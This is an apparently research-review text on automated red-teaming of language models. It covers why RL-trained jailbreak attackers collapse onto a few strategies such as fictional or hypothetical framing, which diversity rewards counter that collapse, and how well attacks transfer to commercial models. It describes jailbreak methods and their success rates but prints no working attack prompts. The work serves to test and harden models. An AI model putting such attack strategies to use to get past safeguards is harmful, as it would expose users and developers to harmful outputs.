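Bullwinkel and colleagues found the problem when they trained an attacker and a target together with GRPO, alternating between the two every ten steps. The attacker settled on a narrow set of framings. After training, attack success against the target fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts that people had circulated online. They suggest that the target had practised against too few kinds of attack. That is plausible, since a competing method reduced attack success on DAN to 10.3%, but they didn't test this explanation by training a target against a more varied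 attacker.

They tested whether predictable wording alone explained the collapse by training attackers against GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed. Without a countermeasure, nearly every attack they inspected presented the request as part of a thriller or crime novel. A bonus for less predictable wording raised the entropy per token from 1.02 to 1.60 and lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, but it did little to diversify the strategies. The average distance in meaning between attacks rose only from 0.30 to 0.34, and the attacks still relied on a few fictional or professional scenarios.

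### Measuring the loss

Tava reproduced the narrowing in an experiment with a measure and a criterion set in advance. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and received a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Its instructions contained no strategies, so it had to find its own. After every second attacker update, the target trained on successful attacks, learning to prefer refusing over the harmful answer it had given. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates.

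The measure, attack diversity retention (ADR), compares the variety of the attacks with their variety before training. After each update, the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 separate requests. A text encoder turns each attack into a vector, and d_b is the average cosine distance between all pairs of valid attacks for request b. After u updates,

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0),

where both sums cover the same requests. In one run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, which gives an ADR of 0.60. The attacker had lost 40% of its original spread.

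A broken attacker that repeats nonsense would also have a low ADR, so Tava did not rely on ADR alone. The ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval had to be below 0.75. First-attempt success had to rise by at least ten percentage points, the attacks had to cover at least 90% of the requests, and no more than 5% of attacks could be invalid. The target had to complete at least two updates, and its refusals of harmless prompts could rise by at most five points.

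All three runs fell short of the criterion after 8 and 16 attacker updates and met it after 24:

| Run | ADR after 24 updates | ADR for attacks of similar length | ASR@1 before and after training (%) | Largest strategy family, share of successes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4, 85 | 79 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0, 58 | 63 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0, 77 | 32 |

In two runs, attack diversity rose before it fell, with ADR peaking at 1.41 and 1.66 within the first two updates. A developer who checked only the start of these runs would have concluded that training increased diversity.

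Part of the later fall is due to the attacks growing longer, since longer texts tend to have closer vectors even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss shrank to about 30%, and the confidence intervals extended above 0.75. The intervals are also somewhat optimistic because Tava stopped training after seeing results below the threshold in all three runs.

The last column shows differences that ADR doesn't measure. The attacks in runs 1 and 3 lost the same share of their spread, but run 1 ended with 79% of its successes in one family, hypothetical framing, while run 3 ended with four families that each had between 17% and 32%. ADR can fall because the attacker drops strategies or because it varies each strategy less. The family labels aren't enough to establish how many strategies remained, because a program assigned each attack to the nearest of seven short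 descriptions using the same encoder as ADR, and nobody counted the strategies by hand.

### Where the narrowing begins

In a second study, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the cause. One new run repeated the original set-up, one kept the target frozen, and one halved the attacker's learning rate. The success rates here are shares of all attacks on the 26 test requests, scored against the untrained target:

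| Run | ADR after 12 updates | ADR after 24 updates | Success after 12 updates (%) | Success after 24 updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and target both trained | 0.89 | 0.55 | 50 | 84 |
| Target frozen | 0.50 | 0.52 | 61 | 67 |
| Both trained, attacker at half the learning rate | 1.00 | 0.71 | 16 | 53 |

The attacker narrowed sooner against a frozen target than against a trained one, so the narrowing doesn't seem to happen because the target keeps closing off other attacks. This fits the results of Bullwinkel and colleagues against GPT-4.1, which didn't adapt either. By the 24th update, the runs with a trained and a frozen target had almost the same ADR, so training the target delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it.

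The size of the delay is uncertain because each set-up had only one run. The runs with a trained and a frozen target had identical settings for the first two updates, yet their ADR already differed by 0.16. The figure of 0.89 is also unusually high, since the three runs of the first study had values of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at the same point. Using the average of all four values instead of 0.89 reduces the gap to the frozen run from 0.40 to 0.27. Each target update was also small, at about twelve optimisation steps, so a target that learned faster might have had a different effect.

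The half-rate run had learned less, which may explain why it appeared to keep its variety. Among checkpoints where 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.71 in that run, 0.87 with the normal learning rate and 0.64 with a frozen target. Slower training delayed the loss of variety and may have reduced it somewhat.

Tava tested six possible causes, using these runs and records from the first study:

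| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The target adapts and closes off other attacks | The attacks narrowed sooner with a frozen target |
| Some kinds of attack succeed more often | Attacks similar to earlier successes did better in all three new runs |
| The reward reinforces those attacks | Successful attacks were more alike than all valid attacks in 72 of 72 updates |
| Each update uses only a sample of the attacks | The samples were as varied as the full sets |
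| A few very large updates do the damage | The half-rate run had only small updates and still lost 30% of its spread |
| The measure mistakes length for similarity | Adjusting for length raised the final ADR by only 0.05 to 0.14 |

In the three runs of the first study, successful attacks were less varied than the full set of attacks at all 72 updates. In the first three updates, they had 73% to 87% of the full set's spread. If success had nothing to do with an attack's content, the successful attacks would be about as varied as the rest. The 72 comparisons aren't independent, because each update builds on the one before it, but the pattern held in all three runs.

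Tava also matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same request from the previous update. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. The advantage was about the same whether or not the target had just been updated, which is evidence against the target quickly learning to block whatever had worked last.

### How a small advantage grows

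When an attacker is rewarded only for success, a tactic that works modestly better than the others can almost completely replace them. Suppose an attacker uses tactics A and B equally often, and A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%. The average reward is 0.55, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. In GRPO, attacks that use A therefore have an average advantage of about +0.1, and attacks that use B have about −0.1.

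For simplicity, assume each update multiplies the attacker's preference for a tactic by e raised to the tactic's average advantage. The odds of choosing A over B then grow by a factor of e^0.2, or 1.22, with each update. A's share rises from 50% to 88% after ten updates and 98% after twenty, even though B still works half the time. An attacker that used each tactic in proportion to its success rate would choose A 55% of the time.

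The training signal also shifts over time from favouring the more successful tactic to discouraging the alternative. When A makes up 88% of attacks, the average reward is close to A's own success rate, so A's advantage is almost zero, while B's is about −0.18.

Tava's records show much the same sequence. For each update, Tava identified the most common four-word opening among the attacks. In the run that trained both models, attacks with this opening had a positive average advantage between updates 9 and 14. From update 17, their average advantage was near zero, while that of the other attacks was between −0.12 and −0.18. By the last four updates, 83% to 88% of attacks used the most common opening. Late in training, attacks with this opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

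Attacks on the same request converged in their openings and overall meaning, but their overlap in three-word sequences barely changed in any run. Measuring only that overlap would have missed the convergence.

These records are consistent with amplification but don't prove it. Tava never changed the reward to see whether the narrowing stopped, and didn't measure whether an update made a given attack more probable. In the first study's runs, a family's over-representation among the successes hardly predicted how much it grew at the next update. The initial advantage could also arise because the target is weaker against some attacks, because the one classifier that served as judge scores some kinds of answer too generously, or because the attacker gets better at the attacks it produces most often. A second judge, checked by people, would help separate these explanations, and a second encoder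 would show how much of the fall in ADR depends on the first encoder.

### When is narrowing a fault?

An attacker trained to succeed as often as possible should converge on the strategies that work best. Convergence may be the right result for estimating how much damage a single determined attacker could do, since a criminal needs only one method that works. If an attacker drops a tactic because the target now resists it, that is also evidence that a fix has worked.

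Varied tactics find more failures if they work on different requests. Suppose each attempt with tactic A has a 60% chance of success on any request, each attempt with tactic B has a 50% chance, and all attempts are independent. Eight attempts with A would succeed at least once on 99.9% of requests, and replacing any of them with B would lower that figure. Now suppose instead that A always works on 60% of requests and never on the rest, while B always works on half of the requests, including half of those where A fails. Eight attempts with A would still succeed on only 60% of requests, but using both tactics would succeed on 80%.

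By this standard, Tava's attackers lost nothing on the test requests. After 24 updates, each of the three attackers in the second study succeeded at least once in eight attempts on every request. Those tests used only 26 requests and the original, untrained target, so they provide little evidence about how the attackers would do on harder tests.

The same convergence is a problem for a developer who wants to know how many weaknesses a model has. About half of the attacks without the dominant opening still succeeded late in training, so the target's resistance doesn't explain why the attacker was dropping them. If the developer fixed the model's weakness to tactic A, an attacker that used A 98% of the time would have only a 15% chance of trying B even once in eight attempts. The model could seem safe because the attacker rarely tried B. A target trained against such an attacker also gets little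 training on the tactics that attacker rarely uses, which is how Bullwinkel and colleagues explain their weak result on DAN.

The case is clearer for selectors. An attacker that always continues or always stops will sometimes be wrong, because the right decision depends on the reply. Always choosing the same skill would be right only if one skill were best in every situation, and none of the sixteen skills that Wen and colleagues tested was.

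A developer could check for harmful narrowing by saving attacks from early in training and rerunning the abandoned tactics on the current target, with the same number of attempts. If they succeed on requests that the final attacker can't solve, training has discarded useful tactics. Tava proposes a more direct experiment that adds a reward for differences between attacks. If variety rose and success stayed the same, the attacker would not have needed to narrow to succeed.

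## What keeps an attacker's strategies diverse?

Rewarding an attacker for differences between its attacks could keep them from growing alike, but requires a way to measure those differences. Most researchers use the distance between text embeddings. *CoFiBreak*, an October 2026 paper on an attacker for multi-turn conversations, shows that this distance depends mostly on what the attacks ask for and much less on how they ask.

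In the paper's test, the similarity between two prompts depended more on whether they shared an intent than on whether they shared a strategy. A language model wrote prompts that combined 50 harmful intents with strategies from two published lists, and two embedding models turned the prompts into vectors. Prompts with the same intent and strategy had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Changing the strategy lowered the similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing the intent lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37.

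This also makes raw distance a poor reward. An attacker might earn more by wandering off the subject than by changing its tactic.

### Removing the intent

One remedy is to remove the part of each vector that identifies the intent. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for the product (1 for a sofa, −1 for a wardrobe) and one for the tactic (0.2 for price, −0.2 for comfort). The two sofa pitches would be (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), with a cosine similarity of 0.92 despite their opposite tactics. The two price pitches, (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.2), would have a similarity of −0.92. Deleting the first number leaves only the tactic, which changes the similarity to −1 for the sofa pitches and 1 for the price pitches.

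In a real embedding, information about the intent is spread over many of the numbers. CoFiBreak uses LEACE, which transforms the vectors so that no linear classifier can recover the intent from them. With 104 intents, LEACE removes at most 103 directions from a space of 3,072. A nonlinear classifier may still be able to recover the intent. The remaining vector also reflects persona, tone and output format, not only strategy, so a large distance can still come from a change of style.

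Removing the intent can change the results substantially. On the AdvBench requests, it reduced the average distance for attacks from ADV-LLM, a trained single-turn attacker, from 0.305 to 0.004, so nearly all their apparent variety came from the requests themselves. TROJail, the attacker of Xiong and colleagues, ranked sixth of ten methods when the paper compared raw embeddings of attacks on the same intent, and first after it removed the intent. TROJail has no diversity reward, so an attacker can score well on this measure without one.

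### Counting strategies

Average distance doesn't show how many strategies an attacker has, because an attacker that alternates between two very different strategies can score higher than one that uses ten moderately different strategies. *CoFiBreak* therefore also counts strategies, using a published list of 397 that wasn't used to train the attacker. For each turn of a conversation, a program finds the 20 closest entries in the list, and a language model picks those that apply and quotes part of the turn as evidence.

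An attacker with more successes usually shows more strategies because there are more attacks to label. Rarefaction, a method from ecology, corrects for this by comparing samples of equal size. The paper shuffles each method's successful attacks 80 times and, for each n, averages the number of distinct strategies among the first n. At equal numbers of successes on HarmBench, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA, depending on the target.

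That ratio treats all 397 entries as separate strategies, although some may be near-synonyms. In a related comparison, CoFiBreak averaged 3.07 strategies per conversation and SEMA averaged 2.67. After the researchers merged the list into seven groups, the averages fell to 1.87 and 1.77. Some of CoFiBreak's lead may therefore come from fine distinctions between similar strategies, even if the labels match tactics that people would recognise.

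### Rewards for novelty

*Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) gave an attacker a bonus for prompts unlike those it had already written. Part of the bonus penalises shared word sequences and part penalises similar embeddings. Both parts compare a new prompt with all the attacker's earlier ones, so repeating a successful prompt should become less rewarding. Choosing words more randomly also increased variety, but by much less than the bonus did. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model increased variety but made the attacker less successful.

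With this bonus, a very small attacker found 196 prompts that led a safety-trained Llama 2 model to give replies a classifier marked as toxic. An attacker that searches widely will find the classifier's errors as well as the target's weaknesses, and some of the published examples look like such errors. In one, the classifier put the probability of toxicity at 94% for a polite reply explaining that a language model can't become a doctor.

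The embedding part of the bonus also weakens as the history grows. Suppose the attacker has written 1,000 prompts and then finds one whose similarity to each of them is 0.1. After ten copies of the new prompt enter the history, its average similarity to the history has risen only from 0.10 to 0.11, so the attacker can keep repeating it and lose almost none of the bonus. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares each prompt with only its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. Ten of those 16 would then be copies, which raises the average similarity to 0.66.

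DiveR-CT also stops rewarding the attacker for ever more harmful replies. The developer sets a threshold for harmfulness. Training raises the weight on harmfulness when the attacks' average is below the threshold and lowers the weight when the average is above it. Once the attacks reach the threshold, the attacker gains more from variety than from further harm.

The threshold also lets researchers compare methods at similar success rates, which is fairer because attackers that succeed less often tend to be more varied. Zhao and colleagues compared DiveR-CT with the curiosity method at three success rates. The curiosity method's original setting matched the highest rate, and they adjusted it to match the other two. At the highest rate, about 87%, DiveR-CT scored 0.75 for variety in wording and the curiosity method scored 0.57. Their scores for variety in meaning were much closer, at 0.378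 and 0.360, and the gap was smaller than the reported uncertainty for the curiosity method alone (±0.024). At the two lower rates, DiveR-CT led by 0.03 and 0.05 in variety of meaning.

Neither method gives its attacker a goal. Each attacker chooses what to ask for, so a new subject counts as novelty even if the tactic is old. In 2024, Beutel and colleagues separated the choice of goal from the choice of tactic. A language model first produces a varied list of goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then writes a series of attacks for one goal, and it can see its earlier attempts and whether they worked. From the second attempt on, its reward is the success score multiplied by how much the attack differs from the most similar earlier one, so a new attack that fails earns little. A length penalty discourages the attacker from adding arbitrary text to make its attacks look different.

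Beutel and colleagues measured the difference after removing the directions that the goals' own embeddings occupy, an earlier form of the intent removal in CoFiBreak. They call what remains the style of an attack. Their results for requests that violate safety policies were:

| Method | Style diversity | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 0.67 | 1 |
| Reward for success only | 0.05 | 96 |
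| Curiosity bonus | 0.21 | 69 |
| Multi-step, difference in the whole embedding | 0.38 | 86 |
| Multi-step, difference in style | 0.48 | 79 |

The last method leads in the middle column partly because its reward uses the same measure. Beutel and colleagues also read the attacks and found those from the curiosity method fairly uniform despite their score.

The success rates call for more caution because they count any reply that a moderation classifier flags, whatever the goal was. Only 3% of the multi-step attacks passed the tests for their specific goals. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the classifier, so their variety is weak evidence of how many ways they had of reaching a given goal. In a second experiment, on prompt injection, the goal-specific test was the only measure of success. There, rewarding differences in style instead of in the whole embedding raised style diversity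 from 0.50 to 0.62, while success fell from 42% to 35%.

More recent attackers still lose diversity when the diversity reward measures only the text. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined two leading attackers for prompt injection, RL-Hammer and PISmith. RL-Hammer's designers had tried rewards for differences in wording and embeddings, and PISmith has a bonus for unpredictable wording, but both attackers kept returning to similar strategies. PISmith succeeded on 69% of its training attempts and RL-Hammer on 33%, but PISmith's attacks were less useful for training a target to resist new ones. A target trained on PISmith's attacks still failed against 47.5% of the strongest unseen attacks, compared with 27.5% for a target trained on RL-Hammer's.

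### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another approach changes the attacker's training objective. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* uses GFlowNet fine-tuning, which trains the attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. In the previous section's example of two tactics with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, the better tactic would end up making up about 55% of attacks instead of replacing the other.

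In practice the method first amplifies differences in reward, because an attacker that samples in proportion to the raw score would produce too many weak prompts. If the probability is proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the reward, setting β to 0.1 raises the better tactic's share from 55% to 73%. Setting β to 0.01 raises it to more than 99.9%, so the attacker again uses almost only one tactic. The full reward also includes a term for natural-sounding text. When β is too small, harmfulness outweighs this term, and the attacker produces strange text that fools the classifier.

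Since a good balance is hard to find, the method uses the GFlowNet only to collect prompts. It then trains the original language model to imitate the high-reward prompts from the collection. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) continues this line of work with a different training objective.

Zhao and colleagues object that the GFlowNet attacker starts from 3,003 toxic prompts that people had collected, and that its objective doesn't reward searching for kinds of attack that are new to it. Proportional sampling can keep an attacker from abandoning a strategy only after the attacker has found it.

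### CoFiBreak's reward

*CoFiBreak* rewards variety both in the strategies an attacker uses and in how it carries them out. The attacker receives an intent and writes all its messages for the conversation in advance. During training, it writes 28 conversations for each intent, and GRPO compares them.

A judge first rates the target's final reply from 0 to 1 on how well it matches the intent (a), how far the target complied (κ) and how detailed the reply is (δ). The score is ½a(κ + δ), so a harmful reply on the wrong subject earns nothing. Only correctly formatted conversations that score above 0.45 qualify for diversity rewards, which prevents the attacker from earning a bonus for unusual attacks that fail.

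The first diversity reward goes to strategies that are rare within the group. A language model labels each message with any of seven broad strategies that apply. For each conversation, pₖ is the share of its labels that belong to strategy k, and p̄ₖ is the average of that share over all qualifying conversations in the group. The reward is

R = −Σ pₖ log p̄ₖ + α Σ pₖ log pₖ.

With α = 0, only the first term remains. Suppose four conversations pass the gate, three using only strategy A and one using only strategy B. The averages are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, so each conversation with A scores −log 0.75, or 0.29, and the one with B scores −log 0.25, or 1.39. Standardising these scores within the group gives advantages of −0.58 and +1.73. If two conversations used each strategy, all four would score 0.69 and the advantages would be zero. The bonus therefore pushes the attacker towards equal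 use of the strategies that work.

A positive α favours conversations that concentrate on few strategies. If the group averages stayed at 0.75 and 0.25, a conversation split evenly between A and B would score 0.84 with α = 0 and 0.14 with α = 1. A conversation that uses only B would score 1.39 in both cases. The paper sets α to 0.3, which gives the mixed conversation a score of 0.63.

The bonus can't bring back a strategy that the attacker has stopped using. If all the qualifying conversations use A, they all score zero. A strategy that the attacker uses 1% of the time appears in only about a quarter of groups of 28, and a conversation that uses it earns the bonus only if it also passes the gate.

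The other diversity rewards concern content. An attacker could use several strategies but give each one the same persona and opening every time. To discourage this, the training program removes the intent from each conversation's embedding, then compares the result with the most similar qualifying conversation in the same group and with the 16 nearest conversations from recent training steps. The second comparison resembles the one in DiveR-CT, but it covers different intents, so it also discourages the attacker from reusing one script for every request.

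The program standardises each reward separately and adds the results:

A = A_success + 0.7 A_strategy + 0.21 A_group + 0.21 A_history.

In the example with four conversations, the strategy bonus therefore adds 1.21 to the total advantage of the conversation with B and subtracts 0.40 from each of the others.

### What each part adds

SEMA is the most useful comparison for CoFiBreak because it has the same base model and a similar success reward but no reward for diversity. On HarmBench, both attackers succeeded on 98.1% of requests within ten attempts against the target that CoFiBreak had trained on. With the intent removed, CoFiBreak's diversity score was 0.363 and SEMA's was 0.197. SEMA did slightly better with one attempt (70.6% versus 68.6%). CoFiBreak did better with one attempt on AdvBench (82.7% versus 77.2%), but it had trained on four-fifths of those requests.

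TROJail had about the same diversity score as CoFiBreak on HarmBench, but it succeeded on only 80.5% of requests within ten attempts. CoFiBreak is therefore notable for combining diversity with a high success rate.

The paper also trained versions of CoFiBreak with one part missing and tested each on 30 HarmBench requests, with five attacks per request:

| Version | Success per attack (%) | Success within five attacks (%) | Diversity |
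|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.7 | 93.3 | 0.259 |
| Without the rare-strategy bonus | 57.3 | 90.0 | 0.235 |
| Without the content bonuses | 60.0 | 93.3 | 0.177 |
| Without removing the intent | 70.7 | 100.0 | 0.220 |
| Without the success gate | 41.3 | 86.7 | 0.321 |

The gate has the largest effect. Without it, the attacker reached the highest diversity in the table, but fewer than half of its attacks worked. Making the gate stricter, by raising its threshold from 0.45 to 0.6, also lowered success per attack, to 56.7%.

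Removing either kind of diversity bonus also lowered the success rate, which suggests that some pressure towards variety helps the attacker find attacks that work. Similarly, Hong and colleagues found that their novelty bonus increased the number of effective prompts on instruction-following targets. But too much pressure lowers success. Roughly doubling the weight on all of CoFiBreak's diversity rewards reduced success within five attacks to 73.3%.

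These tests are so small that a difference of 3.3 points in the third column is a single request. The diversity column uses raw embeddings, a measure the paper advises against, although all the comparisons are between attacks on the same intent. The tests also don't count strategies, so they can't show how much the rare-strategy bonus contributed to CoFiBreak's lead over SEMA on the list of 397.

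Diversity fell to 0.229 when the training reward listed 20 categories of strategy instead of seven. In a test of Qwen2.5 attackers, the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded more often than the 3-billion-parameter model, but its attacks were also less varied.

### A separate place for each strategy

A developer can also reserve a place for each strategy before the search begins, instead of rewarding differences. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, does this with a grid of risk categories by attack styles. It uses the MAP-Elites algorithm, which keeps the best solutions found so far in the cells of a predefined grid (*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, 2026).

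In each round, the algorithm alters a stored prompt and compares the result only with the prompt in the matching cell, so a successful style can't displace a weaker one. For example, the algorithm discards a new role-play prompt that scores 0.8 if the role-play cell already holds one that scores 0.9, but it keeps a slang prompt that scores only 0.3 if the slang cell is empty.

The grid in Rainbow Teaming is an organised collection of exploits, with a prompt in each cell. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* trains attackers to produce new prompts for the cells. Each attacker receives a risk category and a style, and its reward depends partly on whether the attack fits them. The method trains several specialised attackers and draws their training examples from a grid, so that common kinds of attack don't crowd out the rest.

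The paper reports 27.63% better coverage of the grid than leading methods, including a GFlowNet attacker, and a 25.97% higher score on a measure that combines coverage with quality. The other methods had no reward for filling this grid, so the comparison shows that the training worked as intended, but not that the attackers found more of a target's weaknesses.

*Red-Bandit* separates the styles more completely by training an add-on module for each of Rainbow Teaming's ten styles. A selector chooses among the modules during testing. Each module has its own weights, so one style can't replace another during training. A developer can also add a style later without retraining the rest.

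However, modules with separate weights could still learn to write the same kind of prompt. Each module's instructions specify a style, but its reward depends only on whether a safety classifier rates the prompt as unsafe, so ignoring the style doesn't reduce the reward. The reward may also discourage good disguises, since a request that looks harmless to the classifier receives no reward. The advantage of using a classifier is that training requires no calls to the target.

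Red-Bandit's results fit the idea that variety helps over several attempts. Against GPT-4o, one version of the selector succeeded on 29.8% of requests with one attempt and 93.3% with ten. Atoxia, the strongest baseline, rose from 48.2% to 82.4%. These tests counted any reply without a known refusal phrase as a success, and Nguyen and colleagues found that this kind of judge can greatly exaggerate success rates.

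The main limitation of a fixed grid is that its designers choose the categories, so the search can find new prompts for a cell but can't add a style that nobody listed. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* drops the grid and groups prompts into "species" by the similarity of their text. It then breeds new prompts from parents that are close to each other in a graph of these similarities. This allows unplanned groups to form, but if the similarity measure mainly reflects intent, as the embeddings did in *CoFiBreak*, the prompts in a species may share a subject but no tactic.

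### An unstable remedy

A diversity reward can also ruin an attacker. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, an April 2026 paper from NVIDIA, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues trained an attacker to pursue any harmful goal that a developer describes in words. Each of its instructions contains a goal, a specific example and a suggested way to disguise the request, which another language model had written in advance. Training raised the best attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the goals it had trained on, and from 21% to 29% on new goals. Much of the variety in its attacks came from the instructions, and its successful attacks were still slightly less varied than those of the untrained model.

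Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for attacks unlike a fixed set of examples from the untrained model. The result depended on the setting. In one run, success on the training goals fell slightly, success on new goals rose, and the attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. In another, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded.

They couldn't explain the collapse. The two runs used different targets and judges, and one lasted three times as long as the other. Each setting had only one run, so chance could also be the cause. The reward may have contributed too. It gave variety the same weight as success and had no success gate, so an attacker could earn a reward for unusual attacks that failed, as in the version of CoFiBreak without a gate.

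The reward also compared each attack with the old examples and not with the attacker's other new attacks, so the attacker could have earned it by moving all its attacks in the same new direction. In the successful run, the attacks did move further apart from one another as well. But when Padmakumar and colleagues read those attacks, they couldn't identify any new features, so a diversity score had again improved without a difference that people could see.

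### Which methods discover strategies?

Keeping known strategies in use is easier than finding new ones. Rainbow Teaming, *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* and Red-Bandit all spread an attacker's effort over categories that people chose. CoFiBreak's rare-strategy bonus does the same, since an attack that fits none of its seven categories earns no bonus. These methods are still useful to a developer who wants to know whether a target resists a given list of tactics.

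Novelty rewards, GFlowNets and CoFiBreak's content bonuses don't rely on a list of known strategies, so they could lead an attacker to a strategy that nobody has described. But these methods return prompts without grouping them by strategy, and their rewards can't distinguish a new strategy from an old one in a new style. Someone still has to read the attacks and work out which strategies are new. Counting how many of the 397 listed strategies appear in the attacks doesn't solve this, because the count leaves out any strategy that isn't on the list.

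*PIPETTE* comes closest to discovery. It uses dictionary learning, which describes each attack as a combination of a few components from a shared dictionary. The dictionary is built from the attacks themselves and grows during training. The attacker earns a bonus when a successful attack doesn't fit the components found so far. In the furniture shop, a dictionary with components for price and comfort could account for a pitch that combines the two, but not for one based on the fear that the sofa will sell out. The new pitch would earn the bonus the first time, but repeating it would earn little once it was in the dictionary.

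The approach worked well as part of a larger defence. He, Wang and colleagues trained targets on the attacks from PIPETTE, and attacks that adapted to the target then succeeded 0% to 10% of the time on a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. This result also reflects a new way of training the target, so it can't be attributed to the strategy bonus alone. A new component also isn't necessarily a new strategy, since an unfamiliar subject or format could leave part of an attack unexplained. To check whether new components correspond to strategies, a developer could exclude a known tactic from the attacker's early training and see whether it later appears as a separate component.

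## Do learned strategies work on other models?

A developer who runs a long search against one model would like to reuse the results on the next one. Papers often report that this works, but they use the word "transfer" for three different claims. In text transfer, a message written for one target also succeeds on another. In strategy transfer, the attacker uses an old strategy to write new messages that succeed on the new target. In selector transfer, the old rule for choosing among strategies also leads to good choices on the new target.

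Suppose a salesperson moves from a furniture shop to a car dealership. Repeating the old sofa pitch word for word would make no sense, but showing the most expensive item first may still work. It may be a mistake to keep trying that tactic before any other, though, if car buyers respond better to something else.

Text transfer is the easiest claim to test because it only requires sending old messages to a new model, but a failure may only mean that the wording was wrong. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points to defences that seemed robust against fixed benchmarks but failed once attackers could adapt to them. *Experience-Driven Multi-Agent Optimization for Black-Box Jailbreak Attacks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists poor transfer between model families and failure after a model update among the main weaknesses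 of existing attacks. A library of strategies is supposed to avoid both problems.

### Seven evolved skills on two new targets

Wen and colleagues took seven skills that JailbreakSkill had developed from its own failures and tested them on two models that had not been used to develop them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM 5.2. Each skill came from a source run against GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The seven were chosen because they had solved the largest number of previously unsolved requests in their source runs, so they are among the library's best and not a typical sample.

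For each skill and request, the attacker wrote one message and sent it unchanged to the source target and to both new targets. None of the requests had been used to develop the skill. Some came from the same benchmark as the skill, and another 55 came from a separate one, JailbreakBench. The table gives the average success rate of the seven skills, with the lowest and highest single skill in brackets:

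| Requests | Source targets (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | GLM 5.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the skill's own benchmark | 36.2 (16–47) | 40.6 (5–77) | 25.6 (0–58) |
| JailbreakBench | 29.1 (11–49) | 35.3 (11–71) | 20.3 (0–71) |

Individual skills varied widely around these averages. On the held-out requests, two of the seven skills did better on both new targets than on their source target. Three others succeeded on at most 6% of requests on GLM 5.2, including one that had reached 44% on its source target.

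DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an easier target, so the higher average on it doesn't mean that the skills suited it better than the models they came from. Within ten attempts, JailbreakSkill's original sixteen skills had solved 98% of HarmBench requests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 27% to 57% on the three source targets. A skill could lose much of its advantage and still succeed more often there than on its source. GLM 5.2 is more informative. The original skills had solved 61% of requests on it, slightly more than on any source target, yet the evolved skills did about ten points worse on it than on their sources.

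Wen and colleagues show that some evolved skills work on new targets. They don't report how the plain requests or the original sixteen skills did on the same held-out requests, so it's unclear how much the evolved skills add.

Replaying an old message also doesn't test the skill with a newly written one. In this system, the average results over many requests should be similar, because the model that writes the messages is given only the request and the skill's instructions, and nothing about the target. It would have written a new message for GLM 5.2 in the same way as the old one. The test does leave out everything an attacker could do after a failure, such as writing a second version or adjusting the message to the target's reply.

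The success rate can also understate how well a skill transfers, because the judge scored replies from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as a success. One skill succeeded on only 3% of requests on GLM 5.2, but 57 of its 67 replies scored 3 or 4, and they averaged 0.74 on a separate harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The model rarely did everything the request asked, but it often gave specific information.

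### From one small open model to commercial ones

*CoFiBreak* trained its attacker against a single small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, and rewarded it for varied strategies as well as for success. The researchers then replayed the attacker's conversations unchanged on four newer commercial models. This again tests text transfer. The attacker writes all its messages in advance, so it could not have adapted to the new targets anyway.

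The table compares it with SEMA, the similar attacker that has no diversity reward. Both wrote ten conversations for each of 159 HarmBench requests:

| Target | CoFiBreak, ASR@1 (%) | CoFiBreak, ASR@10 (%) | SEMA, ASR@1 (%) | SEMA, ASR@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (training target) | 68.6 | 98.1 | 70.6 | 98.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.8 | 98.7 | 79.8 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.3 | 89.9 | 47.8 | 87.4 |
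| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 52.8 | 6.3 | 24.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.7 | 35.2 | 5.7 | 23.3 |

Success on the training target says little about success elsewhere, since both attackers do far worse on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini.

Averaged over the four new targets, both attackers succeed on about 35% of requests with one attempt. With ten attempts, CoFiBreak reaches 69% and SEMA 58%. We would expect this pattern if variety helps mainly by making later attempts different from earlier ones. CoFiBreak also leads with one attempt on the two most resistant targets, but the numbers are small. On Claude Opus 4.6, it succeeds on 21 requests (13.2%) and SEMA on 10.

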